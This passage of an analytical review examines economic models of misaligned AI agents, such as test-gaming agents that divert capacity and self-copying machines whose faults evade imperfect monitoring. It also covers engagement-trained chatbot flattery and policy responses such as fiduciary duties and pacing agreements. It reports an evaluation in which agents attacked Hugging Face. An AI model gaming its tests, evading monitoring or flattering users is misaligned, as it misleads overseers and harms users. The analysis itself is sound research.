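In the first row, the agent diverts 0.3 because $1/(0.2+0.3)=2$. The risk of a disaster makes profit less valuable to it, so it diverts more. If useful work then becomes more profitable at the margin, diversion falls again. We chose 2.5 to make the two effects cancel exactly, but they usually won't.

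An agent can also have a bad goal without acting on it. If $\psi$ were 0.4 or less in the first row, the agent would lose at least as much as it gained by diverting even a little, so it wouldn't divert anything.

### What prices can and can't do

The change in $\Pi'$ comes from what Pinter calls price discipline. When agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, programmers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want to hire fewer of them and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Total profit is lower, but each extra unit the agents divert now reduces it by more. This restrains the agents even if no owner notices the diversion, but only because the agents care somewhat about profit.

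Shared risk works in the opposite direction. In the model, diversion makes a common disaster more likely, perhaps because an agent attacks other firms' systems. A disaster reduces profits but not the agent's score, since the agent has already passed its test. So when other agents divert more, each agent expects its firm to keep less of its profit and has more reason to divert. This feedback would disappear without the difference between profit and score.

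The two forces can produce more than one stable outcome. Pinter gives an example with one unit of capacity and a disaster that destroys 99% of output. We calculated the last two columns from his formulas:

| Outcome | Diverted capacity | Chance of disaster | Share of income firms expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversion | 0.03 | 14% | 86% |
| Middle | 0.35 | 83% | 18% |
| High diversion | 0.87 | 99% | 2% |

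The technology and the agents' goals are the same in every row. Agents divert little when they expect little diversion, because profits are then worth pursuing, and they divert a lot when they expect a lot. The middle outcome is unstable, because small errors in what agents expect push the economy towards one of the others. In this example $\psi$ is 0.023. If it rose above about 0.027, the low and middle outcomes would vanish, so a slight worsening of the agents' goals could cause a very large increase in diversion.

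Pinter also considers an outside company that controls the agents of many firms. Such a company can see that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which increases its incentive to divert, and that diversion puts all its clients at risk, which reduces that incentive. By our calculation, the second effect is much larger in the low-diversion outcome above, so concentrating control would reduce diversion. With the milder values that Pinter uses for his estimates of real economies, the first effect is larger and concentration would increase diversion. The model therefore doesn't establish whether many small controllers are generally safer than a few large ones.

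### Too much investment or too little

A firm that buys more AI capacity ignores two effects on everyone else. Its extra demand for programmers raises wages, which weakens price discipline, and its agents' diversion adds to the shared risk. In a single-industry economy, firms therefore buy too much capacity, as long as the feedback from risk isn't too strong. In one example, they buy 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people.

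The result can reverse with two industries. Suppose people use software (the first industry) together with devices (the second), and the software agents divert much more capacity from useful work than the device agents do. Adding AI capacity to the device industry produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software agents then return some of their capacity to useful work. In Pinter's example, each extra unit of capacity in the second industry reduces total diversion by 0.021 units, while an extra unit in the first raises it by 0.634. Firms then invest too little in the second industry, and a tax on its capacity would make people worse off.

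A small expansion of the second industry raised welfare in 25 of the 27 variants of this example that Pinter tried. But this result depends on people needing both products. If they could easily replace software with devices, making more devices wouldn't draw the software agents back to useful work.

Owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the agent pursue its score less. They don't always buy too few checks. When every firm checks more, useful production and wages rise, so each firm earns less from its checks than it expected. But moving a little money from capacity to checks, starting from what firms choose on their own, makes people better off because it lowers the risk of a disaster without reducing useful production.

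### Where the proxy and the numbers come from

Pinter takes the gap between the proxy and the owner's goal as given, citing work such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. His model therefore can't explain why a developer would choose a bad reward. He suggests that future models could let firms choose between AI providers, since firms might then leave providers whose agents divert more.

The firms in his model also have more reason to fix the problem than many chatbot companies do, because the owner loses profit when the agent games its tests. The developers in the two-developer game gain from training on engagement. Price discipline works by making an agent put more weight on profit at the margin, which would worsen the problem if the profit came from flattery.

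To estimate the size of the effects, Pinter asked four language models about a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms and collected three sets of answers from each. The central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% to 1.3%. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, and there is only one stable outcome.

These figures are not measurements. The low level of diversion comes mostly from the answers themselves, as Pinter points out, and the models that gave them could be the kind of agent in question. Their answers about bad cases were much less reassuring. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply chances of disaster of about 68% and 83%. One response's range of possible values includes a combination that allows three outcomes, though no response proposed that combination. Data from real firms on how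 much capacity agents divert, and how this changes with prices, would be far more useful.

### Machines that copy themselves

The agents' goals are fixed in Pinter's model, but competition changes the machines' goals in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024). In this economy, machines can make either consumer goods or more machines, and every new machine runs a copy of its maker's software. An efficient machine makes one replacement and spends the rest of its effort on consumer goods.

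Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself instead of one. After 500 generations, it would have about 145 descendants for each descendant of an efficient machine, if nothing else limited their numbers. Each of those descendants would also make slightly fewer goods for people.

The market can prevent this if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. Machines that make too many copies then sell for very little, so their owners have no reason to supply them with much electricity, and they die out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, every machine gets the same electricity, and the ones that make too many copies take over. The only stable outcome is then an economy that makes nothing but machines.

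In the cases in between, buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine has made and can pay less for suspicious machines. Ely and Szentes prove that people still end up with nothing under any imperfect signal, however precise. This happens because very small errors are much harder to detect than larger ones.

A simplified formula of our own shows why. Let a machine that makes $d$ extra copies gain $d$ in growth and lose $kd^2$ because buyers sometimes catch it, where $k$ is higher if the signal is better. It spreads whenever

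$$d-kd^2>0,\quad\text{or}\quad d<\frac1k.$$

With $k=100$, machines spread if they have fewer than 0.01 extra copies. With $k=10{,}000$, the limit falls to 0.0001, but some machines still spread. A theorem about the final outcome doesn't show how soon people would be in danger, and better monitoring can delay the danger considerably. The fastest-spreading machine doubles its numbers relative to the efficient ones in about 280 generations when $k=100$ and about 28,000 when $k=10{,}000$.

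Comparing the latest version with the original would reveal the problem, as it would with the small changes that our review panel missed. A firm could then reinstall the original software. In the model, a firm can never do this because each machine passes on its own code.

*The Selfish Machine* objects more broadly to evolutionary arguments about AI. It argues that people usually choose which AI systems to keep and can select for obedience and against aggression, as breeders do with domestic animals, so even intense competition might not favour selfish systems. The paper accepts that AI systems could be very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision. The objection is persuasive for traits that people can see, such as biting in dogs, but Ely and Szentes are concerned with faults too small for anyone in the market to notice, and planning doesn't make these easier to find.

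### Farmers who refuse to trade

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether AI agents could keep each other aligned without any human control. Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and each needs a partner from the other half to brew beer. An agent can send its beer to people or use it to take over more farms. People choose only the written principles, or *constitution*, that each agent starts with. In the simulations, language models make the agents' decisions and revise the constitutions after every round.

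An agent that sends half its beer to people expands half as fast as one that keeps it all. If all agents trade with each other, those that share die out, as they quickly did in the simulation. Chassang therefore gives some agents a rule to trade only with agents that share.

When everyone shares under this rule, an agent that shares without checking its partners does as well as one that checks. Such agents can become common by chance, and selfish agents can then survive by trading with them. A stricter rule solves this by having agents refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't follow it. It lasted longest of the first rules Chassang tried, but then collapsed more steeply than the others.

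We can see why with a simple calculation. Suppose that a share $p$ of agents follow the strict rule, send half their beer to people and trade only among themselves, while selfish agents trade with each other. A strict agent finds a willing partner with probability $p$ and expands at a rate of $p/2$. A selfish one expands at a rate of $1-p$. The strict agents grow faster only if

$$\frac p2>1-p,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac23.$$

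At 70% they recover from an invasion, but at 60% they shrink, which leaves them with fewer partners and makes them shrink faster.

Chassang proposes a pragmatic rule under which agents share and exclude others only when enough agents follow the rule. When they are in the minority, they behave more like selfish agents and don't fall behind. In the simulation, this rule kept more of the beer going to people, and for longer, than any other rule. But people would get little during the bad periods, and they would have to trust the agents to start sharing again once there were enough of them.

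Sharing is harder to sustain here than in human groups that punish selfish members, because those groups can become stronger by cooperating, whereas giving beer to people never helps the agents expand. Excluding selfish agents also requires each agent to see its partner's constitution before trading. Chassang treats this visibility as something designers can choose to provide, but Ely and Szentes' result suggests that it would have to work almost perfectly if small changes in a constitution were hard to spot.

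Real agents may also change in other ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Chassang notes that the official reports don't suggest that the agents copied themselves. The accounts fit better with agents persuading each other to adopt new aims, and aims can spread this way without their supporters owning more farms.

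## Attempts to change what developers are rewarded for, 2018 to 2026

A company may use a bad reward because good feedback is hard to collect, because the bad reward brings in money, or because its rivals would gain if it stopped. Each cause needs its own remedy. Platforms have experimented most with better feedback. Other proposals would give developers legal or moral duties to their users. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for the industry to slow down together.

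### Asking users about single posts

As in Facebook's "bad for the world" test, a platform can rank posts partly by predicting how users would answer a survey question, such as whether a post was worth their time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys.

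One platform's predictions correlated only weakly with users' real answers (about 0.2). That is too weak to judge a single post but useful for choosing among thousands. If answers and predictions follow a bell curve, showing the 10% of posts with the best predicted answers raises the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for perfect predictions.

When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% over a 15-day test. For a company that cares mainly about return visits, whether such changes seem worthwhile can depend on how long it measures their effects. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse and removed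 some quality checks for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, so they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about long-term use in both cases. Some bad rewards may therefore exist because companies misjudge their own interests, which better measurement could correct. This is more likely for clickbait, which users learn to recognise, than for flattery.

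People answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently, so a company can try out survey questions until it finds one that supports what it already wanted to do. Settings that let users choose for themselves reach few people. Meta found that only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

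It is also hard to know what to ask people about chatbots. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data on 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 language models. Their stated priorities were a poor guide to which concrete features raised their ratings. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found that people who all want truthfulness can mean conflicting things by it. *Compass* (2026) treats preferences as something people work out over time, and proposes helping them reflect while they use a feed.

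### Ranking by agreement between opponents

When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what readers said they wanted, attacks on the readers' opponents stayed about as common. *Bridging* addresses these attacks more directly, by favouring content that people on both sides approve of.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. X at first displayed notes by majority rule, and later replaced this with a bridging algorithm, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

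$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates. The product $f_uf_n$ is the part of the rating that comes from the user and the note being on the same side or opposite sides. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the approval the note gets regardless of the rater's side, and X displays notes whose $i_n$ is high enough.

Suppose that 80 raters are on side A and 20 are on side B:

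| | Approval on side A | Approval on side B | Approval among all raters | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 95% | 25% | 81% | 60% |
| Note 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A majority vote favours the first note because side A has more raters. Bridging favours the second.

Notes reduce reposts of the posts they are attached to, but many appear late or never. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a study in which notes took 24 hours on average to appear, while nearly all misleading posts had a reply debunking them within two hours. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never got enough agreement to be displayed. It also reports that Meta uses a similar system. Any rule that requires agreement between opposing sides will rate a true statement poorly if one side rejects it. The algorithm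 also places people on a single line, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines whether this misses a second kind of disagreement.

### Five altered feeds

Community Notes does not change how the feed is ranked. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to whole feeds during and after the 2024 American election. For up to six months, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds unchanged or altered them in one of five ways. One version ranked compassionate or well-reasoned posts higher and insults and outrage lower. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

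On average, the altered feeds narrowed the gap between users' feelings towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because users felt cooler towards their own party. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences.

Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and the effect on it was only just statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. An earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar change of 2.1 points, which makes chance less likely. As with the Meta election experiments, the effect could be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

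Users spent 19 more seconds a day on X but 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that better feeds needn't conflict with a business that depends on engagement. That is a fair reading of the result for X, but on Facebook and Reddit most of the altered feeds reduced the time users spent. A company that refused to accept any loss of use, as Facebook seemed to with its "bad for the world" model, would have rejected those feeds.

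### Training on what people aspire to

Some researchers want developers to stop relying on users' approval. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people want accurate and honest AI when they think about it, but reward agreement when they rate an answer. They would train AI to be competent without ever sacrificing accuracy, honesty or lawfulness, and let everything else vary by culture.

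Under this proposal, advice on a business plan is good if the business succeeds, whether or not its owner liked the advice. Honesty has to be a separate limit because an AI system rewarded only for outcomes could learn to lie for people's own good. It might exaggerate how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

Kazeev and Phan give two answers to the objection that users will leave for a chatbot that flatters them. The first is that training on ratings is convenient for developers but doesn't make their chatbots commercially better, since the same companies treat sycophancy as a defect and try to remove it. Second, they expect the harms of flattery, such as lower trust in institutions, to build pressure for change, so what is unprofitable now may not stay unprofitable.

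The first answer has some support, because OpenAI withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o after a public outcry. But milder flattery may never cause an outcry. The second answer doesn't help a company that would lose its users in the meantime. Kazeev and Phan partly concede this. They accept that people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so they would let it write the pitch but not invent a testimonial. That rule would forbid the kind of false claims El and Zou looked for in their sales experiment.

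Outcomes are also slow to arrive. A developer can't wait three years to see whether a business survives before it updates a chatbot, so it would need an early sign of success, which would be another proxy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) has a related idea, which is to ask whether people still endorse the result of using an AI system after their preferences have changed. If $\tau$ is the whole course of the interaction and $\theta_T$ is what the person wants at the end of it, the measure is

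$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau)=D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T),$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how far the person, looking back, supports what happened. This would catch advice that people enjoy and later regret. Taken alone, it could miss a chatbot that made someone dependent, because a dependent person may be glad of it. The paper makes it only one of several conditions.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), an interview study of young adults, concludes that improvements to feeds "remain merely aspirational" without a way to earn money from them.

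### A duty of loyalty

A trustee who manages someone else's money is a *fiduciary* and may not invest it for the trustee's own benefit. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (August 2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange proposes treating AI developers similarly. He argues that they control things that matter greatly to users, who can't inspect the training and come to rely on the product over months. Developers also design assistants to seem attentive to users' interests, which he takes as an implied promise to serve those interests.

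He derives four duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty bears most directly on rewards. Lange distinguishes between three kinds of measure:

| What the developer optimises | Lange's view |
|---|---|
| Signals that track benefit to users | No conflict of interest |
| Satisfaction ratings | An imperfect proxy, so at first a question of competence. Disloyal if the developer knows the flaw and leaves it because fixing it would cost engagement |
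| Engagement tied to retention or revenue | A conflict of interest |

A developer must remove a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must stop the conflict from affecting its decisions, or give up the activity if that is impossible too. Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training and tests. He also suggests that independent reviewers check the training against users' interests, and that developers record the reasons for each decision. He doubts that these measures will be enough while engagement is so closely tied to what developers optimise.

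### Proving a breach

A trustee who puts a client's money into the trustee's own company breaks the duty even if the investment does well. Similarly, a user wouldn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a breakdown or a bad decision, which is often very hard. But someone would have to show what the developer based its decision on, and outsiders rarely know. In the GPT-4o case, the evidence about daily return visits came from employees who spoke to reporters.

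Lange's records would help, although staff who expect a regulator to read them may write down the most acceptable reason. Reviewers could compare the stated reasons with the test results. If a company keeps choosing the version with the most return visits over the one its own experts prefer, that is evidence that it favors return visits, whatever reasons its staff recorded.

A similar problem arises with the duty of care, which requires developers to look for harm that builds up slowly. A developer could design its product so that it can't see such harm, and claim that this was to protect privacy. Lange accepts this if privacy is the real reason and otherwise regards it as evasion.

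Lange intends the duties as standards for how companies organise themselves, not as grounds for individual lawsuits. He acknowledges Khan and Pozen's earlier criticism of treating digital platforms as fiduciaries, including their concern that the label could replace stronger regulation. The duties also protect only users, so they would not protect the other person in a quarrel that a chatbot has made worse.

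They could even make flattery harder to remove. Lange describes a developer that makes its assistant disagree more often for users' own good, even though this lowers engagement. This is loyal, but he thinks it can breach good faith because users didn't agree to the change. He would ask for a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. Many people who preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 would presumably have chosen the more flattering option.

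### Rules for behaviour and rules for training

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and the European Union has acted against addictive design. Laws in this area can regulate what a product does or how a company trains it and chooses between versions.

A rule that a chatbot must remind people it is a machine is easy to enforce because an inspector can open the app and check. But a company could obey it and still release whichever version brings the most people back. A ban on training for dependence would apply to the reward itself, but to enforce it, an inspector would need the company's training records and A/B test results.

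Investigators can sometimes demand such documents under existing law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The investigation came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the FTC may not look at engagement at all.

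### Why one company hesitates to stop

A company that restrains itself can lose customers to its rivals, but a law that applied to all of them would prevent this. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The reasoning resembles that of the two-developer game. If one company stops and the others continue, dangerous models still arrive, and the careful company has less money and influence when they do. But the new policy permits a pause only when the race isn't close. If all the leading companies adopted it, none would pause when they were level, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

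On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes it as a plan to slow development, but not stop it, until safety research catches up. Amodei's two main reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that existing safeguards weren't good enough. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours.

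In the first step, companies would give independent evaluators such as METR continuing access to their systems and training, much like employees have. A company can do this without its rivals' agreement. The evaluators could in principle see how a company weights its rewards and which test results it overrules, if their brief covered ordinary products as well as catastrophic risks. Later steps involve coordination between companies and then between countries. Slowing down would give companies more time to notice a bad reward, but it wouldn't change how much money they make from it.

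### When safety looks like a cartel

Holland & Knight explain that American authorities could treat a pacing agreement between rivals as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, which can violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies were asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

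Our two-developer game shows why the authorities worry. An agreement to train on user welfare raises each developer's profit from 7 to 10. An agreement to charge higher prices could do the same. A regulator couldn't tell the two agreements apart from profits alone and would need to know whether users were better off.

Critics see the proposal as a way for the leaders to stay ahead. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers that would protect them from challengers (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Gomez has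 an interest in weakening larger rivals, but the concern doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a joint slowdown could keep today's leaders in front even if they sincerely wanted safety.

It would also delay useful products. If a new model would save ten million people an hour each month, they would lose a total of 60 million hours to a six-month delay. That loss could be worth accepting to avoid a disaster, but much less so if the rules covered harmless products or if foreign companies released similar products anyway.

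Some people think antitrust law already lets companies do what safety requires. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work together on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for an antitrust waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

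This is more convincing for sharing information than for agreeing on speed. A 2014 government statement reassures companies that share technical details of cyber threats, but it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department reopened this service in July and withdrew a 1987 letter a month later, so such an assurance may not last. The debate over whether a slowdown needs special protection continued in November in *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

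### The White House accord

The government chose a voluntary agreement that doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company committed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and have independent board members review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

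In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. After its first meeting, its chair, Jay Clayton, said the group had agreed on how to make sure companies carry out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines for carrying out the accord. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date too.

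An external auditor with real access could make it harder for a company to ignore its own staff's warnings. But the accord is about dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, so a company could meet every deadline and still choose its next chatbot based on how often users come back.
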